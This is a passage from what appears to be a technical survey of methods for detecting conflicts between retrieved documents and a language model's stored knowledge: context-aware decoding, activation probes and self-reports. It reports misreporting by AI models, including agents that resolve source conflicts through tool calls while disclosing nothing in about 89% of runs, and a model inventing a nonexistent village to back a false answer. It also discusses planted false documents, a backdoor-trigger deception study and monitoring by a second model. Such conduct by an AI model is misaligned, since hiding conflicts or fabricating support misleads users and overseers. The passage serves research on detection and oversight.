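"Two" is the most likely answer with or without the document, but the document makes "Three" eight times as likely as it was, so context-aware decoding (CAD) outputs "Three". On questions with substituted names, CAD raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%.

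CAD applies the same α whether or not there is a conflict. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead sets α to the JSD between the two runs, recalculated at every token. In the World Cup example, the JSD is about 0.14 bits, so the adjustment is much smaller. "Three" still has the highest probability, but only by about 49% to 43%.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the JSD tracks conflict by giving Llama 3 70B passages with substituted names and passages edited to agree with the model's own closed-book answer. The highest JSD reached during each answer averaged 0.45 on the conflicting passages and 0.28 on the agreeing ones. The JSD is therefore higher on average when there is a conflict, but it is far from zero without one. These averages don't show how much the individual cases overlap, which would determine a detector's false alarms.

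The table shows how often the model gave the passage's answer.

| Method | Conflicting passages | Agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

CAD worked best when there was a conflict but did considerable harm when there was none. AdaCAD avoided most of that harm by intervening less. Neither method has proved best in general. Augenstein reports that no technique was clearly best in a comparison of many techniques for improving models' use of context.

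Both methods assume that the document is right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They used three phrasings of each question to establish what a model knew, then supplied correct or incorrect documents. These are the percentages of correct answers for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
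|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.0 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary decoding | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| CAD | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| AdaCAD | 91.0 | 2.3 | 83.3 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 88.0 | 22.5 | 82.0 |

When a document was false and the model's memory was correct, the model almost always followed the document, and CAD and AdaCAD made this slightly worse. CAD also made answers worse when memory and document agreed, partly because exaggerating the difference between the runs can produce nonsense, such as strings of underscores.

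The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' own method, which can move towards either source. The JSD determines how far it moves, and the model's confidence determines the direction. It moves towards the document if the highest probability is greater with the document than without it, and towards memory otherwise.

Under this rule, shifting the probabilities by 0.02 can reverse the answer. In the Tokyo example, the highest probability is 0.90 in both runs. If the document had raised Tokyo only to 0.89 (with Paris at 0.06), the method would give Paris a probability of about 80%. At 0.91 (with Paris at 0.04), it would give Tokyo more than 99%.

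Jiang and colleagues also compared signals for deciding which source to favour. Checking whether the most likely token had changed was barely better than chance, and a JSD above 0.5 was less accurate than either of two measures of relative confidence. But the test suited confidence measures, because it left out facts the model got right in only some of the three phrasings. A model that gets a question wrong in all three phrasings is probably less confident than one that gets it right in all three. Confidence is also a doubtful guide to whether a document is true, because a planted document can make a model very confident.

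*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) combines divergence with confidence to stop irrelevant documents from spoiling correct answers. The method compares the model's predictions with and without the document. It keeps the no-document prediction when the JSD between the two runs is low and that prediction is clearly ahead of the runner-up. It requires both conditions because the runs can also be similar when the model is unsure in each. In one example, the model correctly dated the normalization of US–China relations to January 1, 1979, but changed its answer to 1978 after reading a passage about an announcement that year. The method restored the original answer.

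The thresholds were set on Llama 3.1 8B and reused on Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral 3 8B. On each of the three models, the method had the best overall average of those tested. This is some evidence that divergence thresholds can transfer between models, although the same values might not work for detecting contradictions.

### Cost and access

All these measures need at least one extra run of the model, and some need many more:

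| Measure | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Divergence at the first token of the answer | One run on the question without the document |
| AdaCAD | A second run for every token of the answer |
| Coherent persuasion score | Ten complete answers with the document and ten without, plus grouping by meaning |
| Susceptibility score | One run for each context (600 per topic in the Pythia experiments) |

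The first of these can take little extra computation. If a document has 4,000 tokens and the question has 50, the extra run reads only about 1% as much text. Comparing the runs throughout a long answer takes much more, because the model has to generate every token twice. Calculating the divergence also takes time, since a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Tao and Agrawal therefore use only the 50 most likely tokens from each run, which gave nearly the same results as the full vocabulary.

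The operator also needs access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 for this reason. The operator could estimate the probabilities by sampling several answers with and without the document, but only roughly. If a model gives an answer 90% of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten samples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, instead ask the model to state both answers in words.

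### Long answers and agents

Long answers are harder to compare than short ones because most of their tokens have nothing to do with the disputed fact. Wang and colleagues found that the JSD was usually low at the start of long answers, perhaps because models tend to begin with generic phrases. They therefore set a minimum α of 0.3 for summaries. This may help AdaCAD write better summaries, but a detector with the same minimum would register some conflict in every answer.

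Comparing the runs token by token also requires both to continue from the same partly written answer, so that their predictions refer to the same position. Once the model has written "The capital of France is Tokyo, a city in", even the run without the document is likely to predict "Japan", so the divergence may be high at "Tokyo" and low everywhere else. Averaging over the whole answer could hide this peak, while taking the maximum, as Wang and colleagues did, could pick up a harmless difference in wording.

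The method also assumes that the operator can remove the document and leave the question intact. This is easy in a simple RAG system, but not for an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools. Suppose an agent reads a web page with an incorrect software setting, copies the setting into its notes and then edits a file. Deleting the page from the agent's history would leave the setting in the notes and the file, so the two runs might barely differ. Deleting the later steps as well could remove information the agent needs for its next action.

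Some questions can only be answered from the context. If a user asks what time a meeting in an email starts, the model has no stored answer, so the email will cause a large divergence even though nothing conflicts. An operator could instead extract factual claims from the agent's history and test each one as a separate question. This would show whether a claim contradicts the model's stored knowledge, but not whether the claim influenced what the agent did.

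## Can a conflict be read from the model's internal activations?

Comparing output probabilities takes at least one extra run of the model. A probe can avoid this by reading the activations the model already computes as it processes a document. In tests on open models, simple probes are about 90% accurate at telling passages that contradict the model's memory from passages that agree with it. However, the two sets of passages also differ in other ways, so the probes may be detecting those differences instead of the conflict.

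### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the residual stream vector at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

probability of conflict = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the vector and w is the list of weights. If h were (2, −1, 0.5) and w were (1.5, 0.5, −2), then s would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of a conflict would be 0.82. In Llama 3 8B, h has 4,096 numbers.

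To train a probe, researchers run the model on prompts labelled as conflicting or not and save the vectors. They then adjust the probe's weights to reduce its average error, leaving the model unchanged. The error on one prompt is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. In the example, this error is 0.20 if there is a conflict and 1.70 if there isn't. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer to find where the two groups of prompts are easiest to separate.

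### A conflict signal in the middle layers

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes of this kind on questions each paired with two passages, one supporting the model's closed-book answer and one contradicting it. In the main experiment, the contradicting passages came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that Longpre and colleagues made by entity substitution. No question appeared in both the training and test sets.

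In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, the probes did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose from around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 and then declined slightly. Probes trained on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks did noticeably worse after layer 14, which suggests that later components add little information about the conflict.

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict which source the model would follow, using only the contradicting passages. These probes performed best at layer 16, so they suggest that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. That is possible, but a gap of two layers is weak evidence of this order, because a probe's best layer shows where a simple classifier can most easily read the information.

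A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025), shows that some of this information affects the answer. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were more active when the model answered from memory, and others when it answered from the context. With Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, editing the activations to favor memory raised the share of answers that came from memory from 26.6% to 47.5%. But these features were found by comparing two outcomes of a conflict, so the result doesn't show that the conflict probes detect conflict.

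### What the conflict probe may have learned

On NQ-Swap, every passage labelled as a conflict has had a name replaced, which can make the passage inconsistent, as in the earlier example of London and the Washington Monument. Jeripity Venkata notes that such incoherent substitutions are a sign that a passage is implausible. A probe could therefore score well by detecting odd text, without detecting any disagreement with the model's memory.

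Giving the model the same kind of edited passage about facts it doesn't know would separate the two explanations:

| Passage | Model knows the fact? | Conflict? | Score if the probe detects conflict | Score if it detects odd text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | Low | Low |
| Edited | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Original | No | No | Low | Low |
| Edited | No | No | Low | High |

Only the last row distinguishes them. Facts that a model knows tend to be about more popular subjects, so ideally the passages would be identical in both halves of the table. Researchers could do this by training one copy of a model on invented facts, then giving the same passages to that copy and to one that wasn't trained on those facts. None of the probing studies discussed here reports such a test, but several provide partial evidence.

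Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall across layers when they tested Llama 2 7B on Xie and colleagues' passages. Those passages contain no swapped names, which counts against the simplest version of the odd-text explanation. However, a fluent passage can make an absurd claim, such as that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. The supporting passages may also differ in style, since they came from the models that Xie and colleagues tested.

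Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) rule out another simple explanation in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, that the signal reflects only the presence of a passage. They averaged a model's activations on questions alone and on the same questions with a contradicting passage. Adding the difference between the two averages to the residual stream shifted answers towards memory, and subtracting it shifted them towards the context. Differences calculated from irrelevant passages, or from passages that agreed with the answer, had weaker effects. But only the contradicting passages had been edited to give a false answer, so the stronger effect could still come from odd text produced by the editing.

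The same adjustment helped models use retrieved documents, earlier conversations and explicit rules. Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures a general preference for information in the prompt, rather than a mechanism specific to factual conflicts.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) provides the most direct test of a conflict probe. Yen trained probes on NQ-Swap and tested them on a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B had to split biographies of well-known people into separate claims. Each biography contained an altered year. When the instruction invited corrections, the model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The last-layer probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.98.

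This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because untrained probes could also separate the claims. Yen scored the claims using randomly drawn weights, and at the last layer the middle 95% of these random probes had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. (An AUROC of 0.09 separates the groups as well as 0.91 does, with the scores reversed.) The claims were few and similar in form, and many arbitrary directions could apparently separate them. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the trained probe beat the random ones only at the last layer, and only under two of the three methods of drawing random weights. At layer 20, where it was about 88% accurate on NQ-Swap, its AUROC on the new task was only 0.63.

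Even at the last layer, the probe may be separating recalling from copying, because the model recalls a year when it restores it and copies the altered year when it keeps it. Yen tested this on claims that involved no conflict, comparing those that restated the biography with those that added details from memory. The same probe's AUROC was about 0.67, so the difference between recalling and copying probably doesn't explain all of the 0.98, although the two comparisons used different kinds of claim.

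*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) comes closer to the missing control, although it studies deception rather than false documents. One GPT-2 model learned to answer questions correctly, but wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in each model's activations remained after removing the eight strongest directions. For wrong answers, 2.1 to 2.3 times as much remained in the triggered model as in the other, which Nyoma attributes to conflict with the stored truth.

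But the trigger also made the prompt longer, and the measure rises with length. In GPT-2 small, the two conditions without a trigger scored 0.076 (correct answers) and 0.077 (wrong answers), while the triggered condition scored 0.165. Nyoma matched prompt lengths in a later experiment, but it compared lies with truthful answers and included no model that lacked the truth. The results could therefore reflect the trigger instead of a conflict.

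*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing any probe with a second classifier trained on simple features of the prompt, such as its length, subject area, keywords and any year it mentions. A probe is evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier. According to the paper, probing studies usually omit the comparison.

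The difference matters most to an operator when somebody has planted a document. A probe that detected odd text rather than conflict would miss a well-written falsehood and flag a correct but badly edited page.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers have also used probes for source attribution. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues gave four models a false statement followed by an unfinished sentence about the same fact, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They trained probes to predict whether the model would complete the sentence with the false answer or with the answer it had given without the false statement. They discarded prompts that produced any other answer.

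The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The most accurate probes used activations from the feed-forward blocks at the words expressing the relation ("is a citizen of") in the unfinished sentence. From the middle layers onward, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested each probe on a type of fact missing from its training data, and the training and test data shared no subjects or answers. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim. The accuracy of these probes was close to chance for every model except Pythia-1.4B, where it was slightly higher.

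Every prompt contained a false statement, so these probes couldn't succeed just by detecting one, but they could have used the subject's popularity. For all four models, the subject tended to be more common in a large collection of training text when the model answered from memory than when it followed the false statement. The first-token control doesn't fully rule this out, because the first token is often only part of a name.

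There is a further problem with training on conflicts. The prompt offers two possible answers, and researchers infer the source from the one the model gives. A probe trained on such cases might learn how the model resolves a conflict, which may not help when the document and the model's memory agree. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid this with AttriWiki, a method of creating training examples in which only one source can supply the answer. It works as follows:

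1. The researchers take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and select up to three names from each, leaving out names that resemble the page's title.
2. They test whether the model can produce each name without seeing it, using a question, a dialogue and a passage that stops just before the name. If any of these succeeds, they count the name as known.
3. For a known name, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
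4. For an unknown name, the name stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one, so that both groups contain edited text.
5. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called", and the model completes it.

For example, a passage about the Battle of Evesham mentions Henry III, who was king of England at the time. If the model can name him without help, his name is removed from the passage, so a correct completion must come from memory. If it can't, his name stays in, and a correct completion must come from the context. The passage never contradicts the model's memory, so the probe can't learn to detect conflict.

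The probe can draw on every layer. It first learns how much weight to give each one:

combined vector = a₁ × layer 1 vector + a₂ × layer 2 vector + … + a_L × layer L vector

The weights a₁ to a_L add up to 1, and the combined vector goes into an ordinary linear probe. The table shows macro-F1, which scores each source by balancing missed cases against false alarms, then averages the two scores. A perfect classifier scores 1.0. The text-only column shows the score of the better of two classifiers that received the passages but not the model's activations.

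| Model | Text only | Probe, first token of the answer | Probe, last token of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.675 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored slightly higher, at 0.96. The text-only results show that the passages contain some clues to the correct label, but the probes use more than those clues. Probes that read only the final layer scored 0.84 to 0.90, so the middle layers contain useful information that is harder to extract from the final layer.

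Without retraining, the linear probe was 92% to over 99% accurate on two other sets of questions, but a rule that answered "context" whenever there was a passage would have been 100% accurate on both. This is because the set drawn from SQuAD always included a passage containing the answer, while WebQuestions never included a supporting passage.

Brink and colleagues therefore ran harder tests. When they paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, it attributed 87.1% of answers to the context, so it wasn't just detecting that the model knew the fact.

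A probe that only checked whether the answer appeared in the prompt would pass both of those tests. To test for this, the researchers used passages that contained the correct answer in an unrelated setting. Such a probe would always wrongly choose the context on these passages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe was right 72.4% of the time and the small neural network 54.1%. The linear probe must therefore use some other information, although the answer's presence probably still misleads it. The researchers didn't verify that the passages were irrelevant, so some of the apparent errors may be cases where the model did copy the answer.

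The probe also worked on prompts that contained a conflict, though it had seen none in training. On the kind of prompts used by Tighidet and colleagues, its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for their method. This comparison somewhat favours AttriWiki, because its probe reads the first token of the answer, whereas the older probe reads the last token of the prompt. The AttriWiki probe did poorly on some subjects, scoring only 0.37 for Mistral 7B on questions about companies and their products, which its training data hardly covered.

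These results make source attribution from activations more convincing than conflict detection, because the researchers tested for several shortcuts the probe might have used. Knowing an answer's source still doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### When two passages contradict each other

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of inter-context conflict in Llama 3.1 8B. They assembled 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence of six types, including misinformation, changes over time and different people with the same name. They removed some of the evidence from each set to make a consistent version, then trained probes to tell the two versions apart.

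For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle or later layers, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The researchers call this latent awareness, meaning that a linear probe can separate conflicting from consistent evidence using the model's activations. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B often failed to resolve the conflict, answering correctly in only 27.5% of the misinformation cases and 19.5% of those involving changes over time.

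The probes did much worse when the disagreement was implicit. Their AUROC was consistently high for statements that directly supported or opposed a claim, but close to 0.5 for news articles that covered the same event with different political slants.

The consistent versions contain less evidence, so some probes may have detected shorter prompts or fewer passages rather than conflict. Yang and colleagues don't describe a control for length. It is somewhat reassuring that the probes couldn't tell consistent from conflicting versions of the news articles, where the consistent versions also had articles removed. A better test would replace the conflicting passage with an agreeing one of the same length.

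An operator would also need to know whether a probe trained on context-memory conflict gives high scores when two retrieved pages contradict each other. Both kinds of conflict can occur in the same prompt. The operator can detect a contradiction between pages by comparing them, but detecting a conflict with the model's memory requires some measure of what the model has stored.

### Using probes in a deployed system

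Running a probe adds almost no computation. For Llama 3 8B, a probe on one layer needs about 4,000 multiplications, while the model needs roughly 8 billion to process a single token. Preparing the training data takes more resources but is still inexpensive. Brink and colleagues paid $2.33 for the GPT-4o mini calls needed to add Qwen2.5 7B to their existing dataset. They estimate up to 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each model, and training the linear probe took less than a minute.

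The operator has to repeat this work for each new model, and again after an update that changes what the model knows. A probe may also need new training data for a new task, as Bae and colleagues found when their probes trained on facts failed on code. The operator also needs access to the activations, which is possible with downloadable models but generally not for customers of a commercial model.

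The amount of extra computation also depends on what the probe reads. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a RAG system that runs each retrieved statement through the model separately and uses a probe to classify it as agreeing or conflicting with the model's knowledge. This identifies which statements conflict, but requires additional runs. The system then puts markers around the conflicting statements so that the model gives them more weight. This is useful if the model's knowledge is out of date, but it would also give a planted document more influence.

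For long answers, a single reading before the first token may come too early. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applies a probe to every token as a model reasons about text and images. Conflicts affect the reasoning at very few tokens, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by never reporting one. To prevent this, the paper gives those tokens extra weight when training the probe. Probing every token could suit agents better than comparing runs with and without a document, because the operator doesn't have to remove the document from the agent's history.

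Most of the experiments in this section used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest had 20 billion. They show that probes can work on small open models, but not how well the same methods would work on the much larger models that companies deploy.

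## Can a model notice and report a conflict itself?

The simplest way to look for a conflict is to ask the model whether there is one. This needs no access to probabilities or activations, so it works with any commercial model. Recent models often find a contradiction when a user tells them to look for one, but mention it much less often while answering an ordinary question. Their explanations also don't reliably show whether an answer came from stored knowledge or from the context.

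### Noticing the conflict, locating it and giving both answers

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argued that when a model's context contradicts its memory, the model should recognize the conflict, identify the information in dispute, and give both answers so that the user can choose. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 describe 9,083 subjects from memory in about 50 words each. They then altered each description, either by swapping a name, date or number or by replacing the subject itself with another from the same field.

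When asked directly whether a passage conflicted with its knowledge, GPT-3.5 flagged only 14% of the altered descriptions. Almost none of its flags were false alarms, but a "no" was weak evidence that a passage was unaltered. The unaltered passages were the model's own text, which probably helped keep false alarms low. When prompted to write down what it knew and then check the passage sentence by sentence, the model found 73% of the altered descriptions, but about one flag in nine was a false alarm. After fine-tuning on examples from political science, it found 93% of the altered descriptions in geology, and only about 2% of its flags were wrong.

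Locating the conflict was harder than noticing it. The researchers asked a question about either the altered detail or another part of the passage, and GPT-3.5 had to say whether the passage conflicted with its own answer. With the best prompt, it found 47% of the conflicts. When the researchers included a few worked examples in the prompt and asked whether the passage was "consistent" with the model's knowledge, instead of whether it conflicted, GPT-3.5 scored higher at noticing conflicts but much lower at locating them.

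For the third requirement, the model was instructed to answer once from the passage and once from its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 got both answers right 3% of the time with this instruction alone and 57% of the time with the best prompt. GPT-4 got both right 6% and 66% of the time, respectively.

### Conflicts that models leave out of their answers

Operators would usually prefer a model to warn them of conflicts without being asked. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about subjects that share a name, such as the various George Washingtons. Each question came with a passage about each namesake, and a correct response had to include every answer. All 11 models scored above 91% when given one passage at a time. When given all the passages together, with no warning about the conflict, they scored between 10% (Qwen1.5 14B) and 84% (Llama 3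 70B), and GPT-3.5 scored 36%. Adding examples that pointed out the conflict raised GPT-3.5's score to 59%.

Pham and colleagues conclude that models miss subtle conflicts unless the prompt mentions them. Their evidence is that models generally did better on questions with more than four conflicting answers, but this is thin, since six of the 11 models did better and four, including GPT-3.5, did worse. The scores also understate how often models recognized a conflict. The researchers reviewed responses in which GPT-3.5 gave none of the expected answers, and in 99% of them it had declined to answer. It often explained that several people had the same name and asked which one the user meant. WhoQA counts this as a failure, although it is a reasonable response.

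WhoQA's conflicts are between documents, while *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts between a document and the model's memory. It covered five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study used questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, then supplied a document supporting a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice version, the models wrote a short justification before choosing. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 did so most often.

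Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when its justification mentioned the conflict, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict and followed the document anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justification, while Claude did the opposite. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so a user could miss a warning that appears only there.

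Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic requests. In one, a user wanted help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds. The patient in the original exam question needed fluid drained from around the heart, but the document recommended draining it from around the lungs. Claude refused high-stakes requests like this more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 did the task more often, and when it did, it was the most likely to correct the false claim.

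The models flagged false documents less often the more plausible the documents were, from nearly all of the least plausible to only about 25% of the most plausible. This result is partly circular, because the same five models rated the plausibility, and a model that can tell a claim is false will probably rate it as implausible. Still, a warning is least likely when the user would also find the error hard to spot. The models also flagged some correct documents, though much less often.

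Models can fail to report a conflict partly because answering a question is a different task from checking a document. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models with instructions to play two opposing roles, such as a buyer and a seller. The models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but explicitly mentioned it in only 22% of ordinary answers.

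*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports a similar gap for tax problems with contradictory facts. In one problem, a couple filed their taxes both jointly and separately in the same year. GPT-5 mini calculated a tax bill of $6,621 without mentioning the contradiction, but identified it when asked to check the facts. The four most accurate models flagged 75–83% of contradictory problems when checking them, but declined to answer only 0–15% when solving them. Both studies used contradictions within the prompt. These should be easier to find than contradictions between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, because both statements are in the text.

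Agents may disclose even less, because they often act without explanation. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose sources disagreed resolved the conflict by calling a tool in 887 of 1,383 runs, and 876 of those 887 runs contained no text. Across all runs, the agents described the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask the user in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. An instruction meant to resolve the conflicts also made one model, GPT-OSS, less likely to report them. An operator could explicitly require agents to check for conflicts in writing before each tool call.

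A model's activations can also contain information that its answer leaves out, as Yang and colleagues showed by probing for conflicts between passages. This doesn't prove that the model was aware of the conflicts but didn't report them, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Reading the model's stated reasoning

An operator might read a model's reasoning for signs of which source it followed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* tested whether this works by comparing a model's reasoning about the same question under two prompts. In 71 cases, the model followed a false document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The researcher removed phrases that named the source and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers differed and 0.817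 when they were the same, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions.

In one case, a document said that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then partly accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other, rating its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times. Two texts about the same person will be similar whatever they conclude, so a similarity measure can miss a decisive sentence. But the example shows that the correct facts a model lists are a poor guide to which source it will follow.

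The confidence ratings were slightly more useful. For obscure subjects, models gave somewhat higher ratings when they had answered correctly before seeing the document, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. Lower confidence also made a model more likely to follow the document, but this wasn't consistent across models. Claude often followed false documents with high confidence when the instructions told it to use its own knowledge.

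Some models also claimed to have already known the document's false answer. A keyword search found such claims in 4–15% of the responses that followed the document, although about 40% of these matches were false positives. Llama 4 Maverick supported a false location by describing a nonexistent village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska.

### Context-Driven Decomposition

Instead of relying on whatever reasoning a model happens to write, Chen and colleagues developed a prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which makes the model compare its two sources. For the France example, the steps are:

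1. State the answer that the document supports (Tokyo).
2. State the answer that the model's own knowledge supports (Paris).
3. Check whether the two answers conflict.
4. If they do, find the claim responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested CDD on 2,250 questions with passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered. The table shows the percentage of questions that the same model answered correctly. The two right-hand columns give results for two of the four types of alteration.

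| Method | All alterations | Swapped names | Logical contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 44.7 | 43.7 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0 | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Plain instruction to check for conflicts | 73.5 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| CDD | 78.1 | 88.0 | 83.2 |

The plain instruction produced more than two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary RAG. CDD added further gains mainly on passages with swapped names or logical contradictions, and made little difference on those with altered dates or distracting evidence. Omitting the fourth step cut CDD's overall accuracy to 65.1%.

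Gemini's accuracy without a document was 44.7%, so it can't have reached 78.1% just by rejecting the passages and relying on memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the altered passages probably still contained enough correct information to answer the question. The test therefore measures careful reading as well as resistance to false claims.

CDD also made answers worse when the passage was accurate, reducing accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. If a fraction *f* of passages are false, CDD gains 15.1 points on those and loses 17.7 on the rest, so it breaks even when:

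15.1 × *f* = 17.7 × (1 − *f*)

This gives an *f* of about 0.54, so on these figures CDD would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of the retrieved passages were false. Chen and colleagues present CDD as a diagnostic tool rather than a general defense.

They also tested a routing variant. Gemini scored how strongly each passage contradicted its current answer, from 0 to 1, and the system used CDD only if the score was above 0.7. This sent 30% of the altered passages to CDD and gave an accuracy of 68.5%. Using CDD on a random 30% would give an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 63.0 + 0.3 × 78.1, or 67.5%. The model's contradiction score was therefore barely better than chance at finding passages where CDD would help.

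A more basic problem is that CDD prompts the model for its own answer while the document is still in the context, so the document may influence that answer. If a persuasive document made the model give Tokyo in both of the first two steps, CDD would find no conflict. Asking the question separately, without the document, would avoid this.

The written comparison may not determine the final answer either. To test this, Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the models' reasoning. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models changed by at most about 7% of its original value. Yet CDD had improved accuracy on all three, by 2.2 points for Haiku, 4.6 for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

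The Claude models may have benefited from CDD for reasons unrelated to what they wrote in the comparison, or they may have recovered from an obvious error. The result for Gemini is also ambiguous. The inserted sentence contains a denial of the conflict and an instruction to trust the document, so Gemini may just have followed that instruction.

### What determines a model's report of its source

An operator can also ask a model directly whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) examines how models answer this question. A model might reread the document, judge whether the answer fits its own knowledge, or use information left over from producing the answer.

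Their experiments edit the key-value cache, where a transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every token at every layer as it processes text. A token's keys affect how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its values carry the information they receive from it. These vectors depend on the earlier text, so the words "capital of France" can have different cache entries after different documents.

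In each test, the model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. The researchers then edited the cache and asked the model where its answer came from. The model had to reply "context" or "knowledge".

In the first experiment, the document named Tokyo as the capital of France, and the model answered Tokyo. The researchers then deleted the document's cache entries, or replaced them with entries for a sentence about the capital of Canada. If the model reread the document to decide on its reply, either edit should have changed the reply. The edits changed 0% of replies on all four models (7 to 32 billion parameters). The models could quote the replacement sentence, so the new entries were readable.

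The second experiment used pairs of runs in which the model answered Paris. In one run, the document said that Paris was the capital of France, and the model reported "context". In the other, the document was a sentence about melting snow, and the model reported "knowledge". The researchers copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run to the other, without changing the document or any of the words. In 100% of cases, the reply switched to match the run that supplied the entries, in both directions and on all four models.

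The reply therefore depends on information stored while the model was answering, not just on a guess from rereading the document or judging the answer. The operator may need to ask before the system deletes the document and reprocesses the conversation, because reprocessing computes new cache entries and may lose the information.

These results don't show that the replies are accurate. The researchers included only runs in which the model initially gave the expected answer and the expected source. When the document and the model's memory both contain the answer Paris, no independent record shows which source the model used. The stored information might indicate only that a relevant document was present. Afendulev and colleagues leave this question open and state that they do not establish general accuracy.

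A further experiment suggests some connection between the source the model reports and the source it actually uses. On the two smaller models, the researchers calculated the average difference between the values stored with supporting documents and those stored with irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting this difference with enough strength after the answer reversed almost every reply about the source. The same kind of change, made while the model was answering, switched the answer between the document's and the remembered one in 51–85% of cases, even though the instructions favored the original source.

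### Using a second model as a monitor

An operator could instead give the question, document and answer to a second model and ask it to look for a conflict. But the second model has its own stored knowledge, which can bias its judgment.

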